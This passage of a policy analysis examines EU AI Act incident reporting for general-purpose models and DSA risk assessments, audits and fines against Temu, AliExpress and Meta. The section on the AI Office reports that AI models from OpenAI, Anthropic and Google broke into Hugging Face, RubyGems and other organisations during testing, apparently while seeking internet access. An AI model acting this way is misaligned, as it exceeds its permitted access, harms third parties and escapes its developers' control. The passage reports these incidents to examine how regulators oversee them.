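But the company also writes the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the Code does not say how many evaluators are adequate. The company need not grant this access if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be one of its own earlier releases.

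### Incident deadlines and the 2025 template

The Code largely reuses the deadlines for high-risk systems: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm. It adds a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the trained model.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

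The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items that providers must report. The first report covers seven of them: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any advice to the authorities. The provider can add the other two later, namely a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and any failed safeguards, and any related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses. act legal also notes that the form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, even though the process has these three stages.

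The cybersecurity deadline is legally uncertain because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention security breaches. Where the Code and the Act define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails. A company could therefore argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the four harms listed in the Act.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

This gap mattered almost as soon as enforcement began. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had attacked three organisations in tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts a similar incident that Google described in September. OpenAI also confirmed that its systems had earlier got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. *OpenAI confirms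 autonomous AI breaches* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its systems had only been trying to get internet access for harmless tasks.

No incident report to the AI Office is public. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's website, that OpenAI submitted one. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

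Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had sent no official report on the RubyGems incident. Soares says the report was required, while Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. The attack closed a site to new users for four days, which looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code's wording. OpenAI has a better argument under the Act's definition, because it is less obvious that anyone suffered serious harm to property.

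The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, and that some concerned safety while others concerned copyright and transparency. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is roughly one person for each company questioned.

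Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Code's measures on monitoring and outside evaluators address largely the same subjects.

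The Commission had opened no formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. No fine or order against a model provider is public either, although a spokesperson warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

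Any case would have to address the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports that reading because it mentions risks that stem from development. But the Act is product law, which centres on placing things on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. The Commission's case looks strongest where the company had already released the model. It is much harder to apply the Act to a model that never reaches the market, even if that model breaks into somebody else's computers.

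### What the public can see

The AI Office receives far more than the public does under the Code.

| Information | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Company's overall safety framework | Full text within five business days of approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | Full text, with redactions only where national security law demands them | A summary, on the same condition |
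| Examples from the company's tests | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Nothing required |
| Serious incident reports | First report within two to 15 days | Nothing required |
| Detailed description of the model's architecture | On request | Nothing required |

Even the summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone attack a power station could help the next attacker. But that does not explain why the public cannot see how many incidents each company reported, or how quickly. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. The AI Office can also depend on those decisions. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, the European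 Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

The Code gives users' reports a weak role in monitoring. It lists user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and regular talks with affected people as optional methods. For serious incidents, signatories must tell users about direct reporting channels, but only "if available".

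Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to stop taking his heart medicine and he ends up in hospital. If he tells the company, it may have 15 days to report the incident to the AI Office. But the Code does not entitle him to a reply, or to know whether the company reported the incident. The nine items in the report do not include how the company found out, so the AI Office could not easily tell whether the company's monitoring detected the incident or the man had to report it himself. He can also complain directly to the AI Office, which, Mätzler notes, has opened separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models.

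The Code comes closest to a participatory audit where it advises companies on gathering background information about a risk. It suggests surveys, community consultations and interviews with lay people to learn how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. A company could do a literature review instead, and it still decides which risks are acceptable even if it consults the public.

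## How does the yearly cycle of risk assessment and audit work for large platforms?

Very large platforms and search engines must publish reports on their risk assessments and their yearly outside audits. Makers of general-purpose models, by contrast, can keep most of their risk assessment reports between themselves and the AI Office. TikTok is a convenient example because its reports are public and it was among the first 19 services the Commission designated, in April 2023.

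### One round, from designation to publication

The special duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, and the first risk assessment is due by that day. For the first 19 services, that day fell in August 2023, according to the European Commission. Their first audit reports were due between 28 August and 4 September 2024, depending on when each company acknowledged the designation.

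| Date | What the DSA required of TikTok | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Late August 2023 | Finish the first risk assessment and act on the risks | 34, 35 |
| From late August 2023 | Cooperate with an auditor, whose first report covers the period from this date | 37 |
| Late August 2024 | Finish the second risk assessment | 34 |
| By 4 September 2024 at the latest | Have the first audit report | 37 |
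| Within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations | Adopt a written reply | 37 |
| Within three months of receiving the audit report | Publish the risk assessment, the measures taken, the audit report and the reply | 42 |

TikTok could therefore keep an assessment from August 2023 unpublished until about the start of December 2024. The large services published a second set of reports in November 2025, according to *From First to Second Iteration*, an analysis by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD. ChatGPT's duties start at the end of December 2026, so under the same deadlines its first assessment can stay unpublished until about the end of March 2028.

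Article 42 requires companies to send their reports to the regulators "without undue delay", but sets only the three-month limit for publishing them. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, describes the rule more strictly, writing that companies must publish their reports "without undue delay" once they have completed them. Companies may remove confidential information, and anything that could endanger security or harm users, from the public version. They must then give the regulators the full text and their reasons for the cuts.

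Besides the yearly assessment, a company must assess the risks before it introduces any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on them. The DSA does not define a critical impact, so the company decides first whether a new feature needs an assessment. The auditor later checks that decision, possibly months after millions of people have started using the feature.

### What the company must look for

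Article 34 lists four groups of systemic risk, in the DSA's sense of the term:

- the spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech or dangerous products
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

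The company must examine how five parts of its service affect these risks: its recommender systems and other algorithms, its content moderation, its terms and how it enforces them, its advertising systems, and its handling of data. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as through fake accounts, and how quickly harmful material can spread. In its assessment, the company must account for differences between countries and languages, since a filter that catches threats in English may miss them in Estonian.

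The list covers much more than illegal posts. Even harmless dance videos can be part of a risk if the app's design makes it hard for a child to stop watching them.

### One risk worked through

The test case in *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) is compulsive use of TikTok by minors. The design features at issue are infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system.

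Suppose TikTok has 10 million users aged 13 to 17 in the EU, and a survey finds that 3% of them, or 300,000 teenagers, regularly lose sleep because they cannot stop watching. Article 34 requires the company to consider the severity and probability of each risk. The recitals suggest judging severity by how many people the harm could affect, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation.

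An assessor who thinks of tired mornings might rate the severity of this risk as two out of five, while another who thinks of failed exams might rate it as four. Probability could be rated as five because the harm is already happening, or as one because any one teenager has only a 3% chance of suffering it. If the company multiplies the two scores, a common method in risk management, the same survey could produce a result anywhere from two to 20 out of 25. The DSA does not settle which number is right, or require a company to use numbers at all.

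Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. It lists 11 kinds that a company may use, including redesigning the service, changing its recommender system, and adding age checks or parental controls. Suppose TikTok turns off autoplay and notifications for minors at night, and the share of them losing sleep falls from 3% to 2.4%. The company could fairly report that it had reduced the problem by a fifth, and a regulator could fairly point out that 240,000 teenagers were still losing sleep.

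TikTok could go further and stop personalising videos for minors altogether. But it must consider how its measures affect fundamental rights, and teenagers who use the app to find news or other people with the same illness might lose something they value. Cost also matters, but the recitals tie proportionality partly to the company's economic capacity, so a very profitable company would find it harder to reject a measure as too expensive.

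All of this depends on which users the company counts as minors. A 12-year-old who told TikTok she was 19 would not be included in the survey of minors or protected by the night-time settings.

### Compliance officers

Article 41 requires every very large service to have compliance officers who are independent of its operations. They must ensure that the company identifies and reports all relevant risks and takes suitable measures. They also organise and supervise the company's part in the audit. Their head reports directly to top management, which must approve the company's strategy on these risks at least once a year.

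Nobody may remove the head of compliance without top management's approval. This helps protect a head of compliance who wants to switch off autoplay from a product manager who needs viewing time to rise, but it offers less protection if top management sides with the product manager.

### How the audit works

The audit covers the risk assessment and all the service's other duties under Chapter III of the DSA, including those on complaints and advertising, as well as any commitments the company has made under the DSA's voluntary codes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must carry out the audit.

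Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. Before choosing their methods, they estimate how likely they are to reach a wrong conclusion about each duty. They consider how prone the service is to breaking the rule, whether the company's controls would catch a mistake, and whether the audit might miss one. They must also set a materiality threshold, the point at which errors become large enough to affect the verdict.

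The auditor gives a verdict on each duty, and these determine the overall opinion.

| Verdict | What it means for one duty | When it is the overall opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied | Every verdict is positive |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor comments on its benchmarks or recommends improvements | At least one verdict has comments and none is negative |
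| Negative | The company did not comply | At least one verdict is negative |

A company that fails one duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as a company that fails 20, so anyone comparing services has to read the separate verdict on each duty.

If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company has a month to explain in writing what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the breach.

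The company must give the auditor access to the data, staff, premises and test environments that the audit requires. The regulation requires the auditor to test the company's internal controls and analyse its compliance with every duty. The auditor has to test the service itself, including its algorithms, only if it has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary.

For TikTok's night-time settings, an auditor could test whether staff review the settings every month and analyse the company's records of how they work. If the auditor had no doubts about those records, they might never open an account as a 14-year-old to see what the app does at 2 a.m. The regulation's recitals go further and recommend tests for algorithmic systems, such as simulations, collecting data from the live service, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, but the binding articles leave more to the auditor's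 judgement.

The auditor also starts from the company's own benchmarks. If TikTok aims to reduce night-time use by minors by 5%, that target helps define the audit criteria. An auditor who finds that the company complied but thinks the target is too modest gives a verdict of "positive with comments". This partly supports Rezk and colleagues' concern about convenient benchmarks.

Still, a company must do more than meet its target to get a positive verdict. The auditor must judge whether the company identified and assessed its risks appropriately, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor must also compare the situation before and after the company's mitigation measures, and consider whether it had good reason to leave out any of the 11 kinds listed in Article 35. A conscientious auditor could conclude that a 5% target was inadequate even if the company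 met it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The audited company chooses the auditor and pays the bill. The DSA sets several limits to protect the auditor's independence:

- The fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must not do so in the following 12.
- The same auditor may not audit the service for more than 10 years in a row.

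A firm that helped TikTok design its DSA controls would be excluded from auditing them for a time, but the firm that audits its financial accounts would not be. Several firms can share an audit and pool their expertise, but each must be independent. The company may not influence the auditor's methods or choice of samples, and the contract between them must be attached to the audit report.

These rules deal with direct conflicts of interest better than with an auditor's wish to be hired again. A firm can hold the contract for a decade, and the company it criticises this year decides whether to renew that contract. The auditor must also check whether the previous year's audit followed the rules. If the same firm did both audits, it has to explain how it stayed objective about its own work.

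### The Board's yearly report on risks

The DSA also requires an overview of risks across all the services, which the Board for Digital Services writes each year in cooperation with the Commission. The Board adopted the second edition in Brussels on 1 July 2026, according to *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026), an announcement by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That edition covers the year to 16 February 2026 and draws on the published assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, along with audits, research and evidence from civil society.

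Every service identified risks from illegal content. Nearly all mentioned illegal products or services, and the examples from companies and civil society groups range from unsafe toys to weapons. Members of the Board also cited forged passports. Online marketplaces described banned sellers who return under new identities and generative AI that produces realistic fake reviews in bulk. Temu added that some traders outside the EU may not know the EU's product rules.

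Risks to minors are among the most prominent in the European Board for Digital Services report. They include grooming, harmful content, unsafe account settings and addictive design. The Board says recommender systems built to maximise time on a platform may lead to compulsive use. It also describes sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, and concerns about how AI chatbots affect young people's mental health.

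EFCSN's *Elections, health, scams* (2026) discusses another part of the report, on disinformation. EFCSN, a network of fact-checkers that gave evidence to the Board, reads the report as confirming that disinformation is a recurring risk with real consequences for elections and public health.

MLex's *Online platforms adopting safety features for minors in EU, advisory group says* (2026) lists changes to terms and conditions, content moderation, and design features such as blurring and warning labels among the most common measures to protect minors. Some services also turn off infinite scroll and autoplay for minors by default, which is similar to the measure in the TikTok example.

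The Board does not judge whether these measures work. Article 35 requires its yearly report to include best practices, but the Board says it has not singled out any measure as "best" or even "good", though it hopes to in future editions. It also says the report is neither guidance on compliance nor an assessment of any company. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first edition, argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically and make more use of research by academics and civil society. The second edition does include risks that companies left out, if several independent experts corroborate them.

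The report may still affect audits. Under the delegated regulation, outside evidence can raise "reasonable doubts" if it points to a risk of a wrong audit conclusion, and the regulation lists the Board's reports as such evidence. An auditor who reads in the report that engagement-driven recommender systems may cause compulsive use has good reason to test TikTok's own system. The auditor could still argue that a general warning casts no doubt on one company's figures, and the regulation does not define how specific the evidence must be.

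### What the law leaves open

The DSA sets out in some detail what companies must assess, but Sekwenz and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify a method, which rights to prioritise, or which indicators would credibly show that a service infringes a right. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the four groups of risk as a "long list of broad and ambiguous topics".

The DSA sets no threshold for when a risk becomes systemic or when a remaining risk is acceptable. In the TikTok example, it does not specify whether 240,000 teenagers losing sleep is too many. It also does not rank the rights that a measure may bring into conflict. For example, removing more borderline posts may protect people from abuse but silence others who broke no rule. Under the recitals, platforms should pay particular attention to freedom of expression, but the recitals do not specify how much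 abuse platforms should tolerate to protect it.

This freedom has some justification, because a marketplace and a search engine create different risks, and a fixed checklist written in 2022 would probably have missed AI companions. Liberties and EPD accept that the lack of guidelines may have helped companies find problems that a rigid structure would have missed. But they argue that the Commission has now seen enough assessments to set a more consistent framework, so that researchers and watchdogs can compare services. For example, if TikTok reports a risk of eight out of 25 and Instagram reports "medium", readers can't tell from those ratings which service is safer for a 14-year-old.

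Under Article 35, the European Commission may issue guidelines on measures against specific risks, but Article 34 contains no similar provision for the risk assessment itself. The Commission has adopted guidelines on protecting minors under Article 28 and uses them as a benchmark in enforcement. These guidelines give TikTok and its auditor a clearer standard for assessing compulsive use than they would have for risks such as harm to public debate.

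### Proposed methods

Researchers have proposed structured methods to fill the gap. Malgieri and Santos, whose work Sekwenz and colleagues build on, distinguish violations of a right from interferences with it. A court usually decides that a violation either occurred or did not, but an interference can be slight or serious, so a company can assess its seriousness without first deciding whether a court would find a violation. Bogucka and colleagues proposed a template for AI systems covering context, risks, countermeasures, benefits and responsibilities, though they designed it around the AI Act and other AI standards.

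The toolkit in *Click, Branch, Audit*, published in September 2026, applies this kind of thinking to the DSA. It is a decision tree that runs in a web browser and covers only the second group of risks, those to fundamental rights. The assessor works through eight steps:

1. Check that the DSA's rules for very large services apply.
2. Describe the system's purpose, operator and field of use.
3. Divide it into subsystems, such as the interface, the recommender system and content moderation.
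4. List who is affected by each subsystem, directly or indirectly, and how well they could cope.
5. Identify which rights the subsystem interferes with, and whether the interference is justified.
6. Rate how serious the interference is and what it does to people.
7. Record the reasoning, the evidence and any uncertainty.
8. Draw a diagram that links each subsystem to the rights it affects.

In step four, the toolkit treats vulnerability as depending on circumstances instead of assigning it to fixed groups. Two 15-year-olds may spend the same amount of time on TikTok, but the one whose classmates arrange everything there will find it harder to leave.

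Step five follows Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The assessor asks whether the interference with a right has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate. This test works well for a decision to delete a post, where a platform can point to a rule and a purpose, but it is harder to apply to autoplay, which no law requires and whose main purpose may be to keep people watching.

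In step six, the assessor rates the interference by severity, scope, duration and reversibility. Separate ratings cover harm to well-being and financial loss, and whether people can recover from each. The assessor then records the seriousness of a risk separately from the strength of the evidence for it. This would help with the TikTok survey, because a company could no longer present weak evidence of a serious harm as a low risk.

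Sekwenz and colleagues developed the toolkit through three workshops with four, 11 and 20 participants. The first group included co-authors of the paper, and nearly half of its comments suggested improvements. The third group consisted of 11 academics, four people from industry, four from civil society and one from a public authority.

The researchers also had an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, complete the assessment while playing different roles, including a regulator, an auditor and a platform's compliance team. The scenario was an AI tool that produces sexualised images of people without their consent. All the simulated assessors rated the interference with children's rights at least three out of five. For discrimination, the compliance team gave a two, the Commission a three, the academic a four and the campaign group a five. On consumer protection, the auditor found no infringement,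 while the campaign group found a serious one.

Sekwenz and colleagues stress that these results are synthetic and not empirical evidence. The model may have reproduced a common idea of how compliance teams and campaigners behave. But the exercise shows that assessors can follow the same eight steps on the same facts and still disagree widely. One disagreement was easy to trace. The compliance team rated financial loss much higher than the regulator did, apparently because it counted the platform's own losses instead of the users'. An ordinary written report could have hidden that misunderstanding behind a single overall score.

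Nobody has yet reported using the toolkit in a real DSA audit, and the workshops did not measure whether people agree more often when they use it. The researchers acknowledge that dividing a platform into parts can miss risks that arise when the parts interact. Compulsive use is probably one of these risks. Autoplay, notifications and the recommender system might each receive a modest score, even though a teenager encounters all three at once.

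## Have the platforms' risk assessments and audits held up?

The platforms' risk assessments and audits have not held up very well so far. Very large services have published three rounds of reports since November 2024, and in each of the first two rounds auditors found breaches at most of the services they examined. The Commission has since fined two online marketplaces over how they handled the risk of illegal products. It has also provisionally accused Meta of doing too little about scam advertisements, a risk Meta had identified in its yearly reports. But the reports have become fuller with practice, and a few auditors have been blunt with the companies that pay them.

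### What the auditors concluded

The most detailed count is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 audits from the second round. KPMG audits some very large services itself, so it is not neutral. Nineteen of the 23 audits gave a negative overall opinion. Snapchat's opinion was positive with comments, and only the adult site Stripchat received an entirely positive one. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the Commission was already investigating the two platforms' compliance with so many of their duties.

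KPMG counts 84% of 19 first-round audits, or 16, as negative. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18, possibly because it treats audits without a clear overall opinion differently.

These totals look worse than they are, because failing one duty makes the whole opinion negative. Of the second-round verdicts on individual duties, 6% were negative, down from 11% a year earlier, and 79% were positive, up from 72%. Companies most often failed the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can contest the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative verdict on this duty, up from 15%.

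Negative verdicts on the risk duties themselves were rarer, but so were clean passes:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how the service's design affects them, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
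| Take effective measures, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors, Article 28(1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |

Checking that a company has kept a document is much easier than checking that the document is right. KPMG attributes the many comments to how broadly and subjectively people can read Articles 34 and 35, and thinks more guidance is needed.

Auditors seem to have preferred checking paperwork, which is easier than judging whether a risk assessment is right. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round audits and found that auditors mostly checked whether the company had a documented process, had linked its risks to measures, and had paperwork that matched the law's formal requirements. When they recommended improvements, they usually asked for clearer policies or better documentation. An auditor working this way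 could approve a TikTok assessment that rated teenagers' lost sleep as two out of five as readily as one that rated it as four, provided the company had written down its reasons.

Auditors also did little technical testing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube on the transparency of recommender systems, advertising based on profiles of minors, and advertising based on sensitive data. The auditors checked the same duties with inconsistent methods and did not examine the AI systems in much depth. They followed an assurance standard rooted in financial auditing, which has them inspect documents, interview managers, watch procedures and repeat some of them. This approach suits a payroll control, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today, but is less suited to a recommender system, which responds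 to each user and can behave differently an hour later.

Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research which found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment. An auditor would not find this error by reading the company's description of the feature, but might notice it quickly by opening a new account and scrolling. Solarova and colleagues therefore propose that auditors simulate users with accounts that behave in planned ways, and record how the algorithm responds.

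The figures companies publish about their own conduct pose a similar problem. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined audit reports from 19 very large services and found significant problems in how auditors verified companies' transparency practices.

A good audit result has also been a poor predictor of the Commission's view. Stripchat and Snapchat had the two best results in the second round of audits. In the first half of 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Stripchat and three other porn sites, criticising their risk assessments and their reliance on visitors to declare their own age. Sarah K (2026) reports in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, that the Commission is also investigating whether Snapchat exposes minors to grooming and criminal recruitment. The Commission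 has not reached a final decision in either case, so the auditors could still be right.

### What the risk assessments contain

Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, calls the risk assessments rare documents in which tech companies publicly confront the risks they may pose to society. The assessments are a gain, since no EU law before the DSA required search engines to document each year how they might harm elections. Reviewers have been less impressed by the assessments' content.

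Liberties and EPD compared the first and second rounds on elections and public debate for Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X, and found no substantive progress. According to EPD, the companies still largely blamed outsiders for the risks instead of examining their own design. Blaming outsiders is convenient for a company because it can respond to foreign trolls by removing more of them. If it found that its recommender system spreads the trolls' posts because people stay to argue under them, it might have to change something that earns it money.

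There is also little evidence on whether the platforms' mitigation measures work. *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, published by the digital rights network EDRi, notes that reviews of the first round had already found a lack of robust data on mitigation.

The first official overview of systemic risks described the platforms' measures as generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. The Commission's later cases against several of these companies are hard to reconcile with that assessment.

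*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) compares the third-round reports available by 1 December 2026, when some were still to come. Most companies now measure their protection of children against the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, and Meta says it has "fully integrated" them. Snapchat added the risks of children under 13 getting onto its platform and of criminals recruiting minors there. In 2025 most companies described AI as an emerging threat, but they now consider it under all kinds of harm. Google, for example, added the risks of people using AI when they are thinking about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

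Longer reports do not always provide better evidence. TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. But Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether this covers all the synthetic content on the platform. Without knowing how many AI-generated videos users uploaded, readers cannot tell whether TikTok labelled most of them or a small share. If users uploaded 80 million, TikTok labelled about 95% of them, but if they uploaded 750 million, it labelled only about 10%.

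In its new assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as images people make elsewhere and then post on X. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images. EPD's complaint that platforms blame outsiders fits this case well.

### The Temu decision

The Commission first fined a company for a poor risk assessment on 28 May 2026, when it ordered Temu to pay €200 million. Its only earlier DSA fine, against X, concerned transparency. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, had filed complaints about Temu in May 2024 (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). The Commission opened formal proceedings in October 2024 and issued preliminary findings in July 2025.

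According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping, although specific evidence about its own service existed, including public reports and product tests. Temu seriously underestimated how often shoppers would come across illegal items and failed to examine properly how its recommender system and influencer programme could spread them.

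The last point matters because a marketplace also helps promote what traders upload. Suppose a trader lists a rattle with a part that can come off and choke a baby. If the rattle sells well, the recommender system may show it to more parents, and influencers who earn a commission on sales have a reason to promote it. Temu could not estimate how many babies would end up with the rattle just by counting illegal listings. Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University told Jahangir that the Commission had never before acknowledged influencer marketing as a risk factor of this kind.

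To test Temu's claims, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products as an ordinary customer would and test them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high safety risks, because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities also found high rates of non-compliance in the product categories they tested. BEUC had published its own tests in February 2025, in which toys from Temu contained phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm, at up to 240 times the legal limit.

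The Commission's press release gives no exact percentages or sample sizes. The results also cover only some kinds of product, so they cannot show what share of everything on Temu is unsafe. They are still enough to show that Temu's risk assessment was bad. Temu would have learned more by buying a few dozen chargers from its own traders and having them tested than from general information about the industry.

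Temu called the fine disproportionate. It said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect improvements it had since made to its systems. Its point about timing is fair, because the Commission fined the company just over two years after the complaints that helped start the case. But the Commission also relied on an interim assessment from 2025, and later improvements do not change how well Temu judged its risks in 2024.

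Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit a plan for fixing its risk assessment. The Board for Digital Services then had a month to give an opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reported on 26 October that the EU had backed the plan.

Three weeks later the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Temu, this time about its measures against illegal products. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* lists ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and ineffective sanctions. Rijo (2026), in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*, gives the details:

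- Temu asks sellers for safety test reports on only a very small share of products, and often does not check the reports it gets.
- It classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but does not give them priority in physical checks.
- It often fails to follow up on the results of spot checks, and it did not inspect more products as the number of listings grew.
- Its moderation looks mainly at the information in a listing, so it can miss a fault in the product itself.
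- When it closes a shop for breaking the rules, the trader can keep selling through other shops.

The accepted plan and the new findings are consistent, because the plan covers how Temu assesses risks and the findings cover what it does about them. A company could assess the risks of dangerous chargers well and still sell the chargers. As Rijo points out, the Commission again published no figures. Temu can now examine the file and reply, and the Commission can fine Temu again only if it confirms the breach.

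### The larger fine for AliExpress

The Commission has announced one other DSA fine since May. On 20 July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA fine so far, for failing to deal adequately with unsafe and counterfeit goods (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*).

This case also depended on evidence. AliExpress had underestimated the number of illegal offers because it relied on a single measure that captured only part of its moderation work, according to Ernicke in *Digital Services Act*. A single measure can mislead. For example, if a marketplace counts only the illegal listings that its software deletes, the count falls when the software gets worse at finding them, and the marketplace appears safer.

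AliExpress said the fine was disproportionate and did not reflect the significant improvements it had made. The fine covers conduct until at least June 2025, when the Commission accepted binding commitments from the company on other parts of the case. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes such commitments as effectively a settlement. By making them, AliExpress avoided a fine for some failings, but not for its handling of illegal products. The company had until 20 October to submit an action plan.

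### Preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission published its provisional view that Meta had broken the DSA by failing to protect people from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In a typical case, someone clicks on a fake video of a well-known person who claims to have grown rich from an investment, and lands on a fraudulent page that asks for their payment details. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) refers to millions of deceptive advertisements that people in the EU saw billions of times.

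The Commission provisionally criticises both how Meta assessed the risk of scam advertisements and what it did to reduce that risk. It says Meta did not properly judge the risk's severity and probability or study the tactics that scammers repeatedly use. It also says Meta did not do enough to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them. The Commission suggests that Meta verify who its advertisers are, make it easier to report many advertisements at once, and exchange warnings with banks.

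Most damagingly, the Commission says that Meta identified the risk in its first four yearly assessments, that the risk remained largely unchanged throughout, and that Meta failed to learn from experience. Because scammers adapt, a platform may have to work hard just to keep the problem from growing, so an unchanged risk does not prove that Meta did nothing. To make that case, Meta would need to show that it had changed its measures as the scammers changed their methods. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024, so Meta was already under investigation when most of those assessments fell due.

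Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it fights scams, according to an Associated Press report carried in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta now has the right to see the file and reply. It had just settled a different dispute with the Commission, which accepted its commitments on handling complaints in November, EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports.

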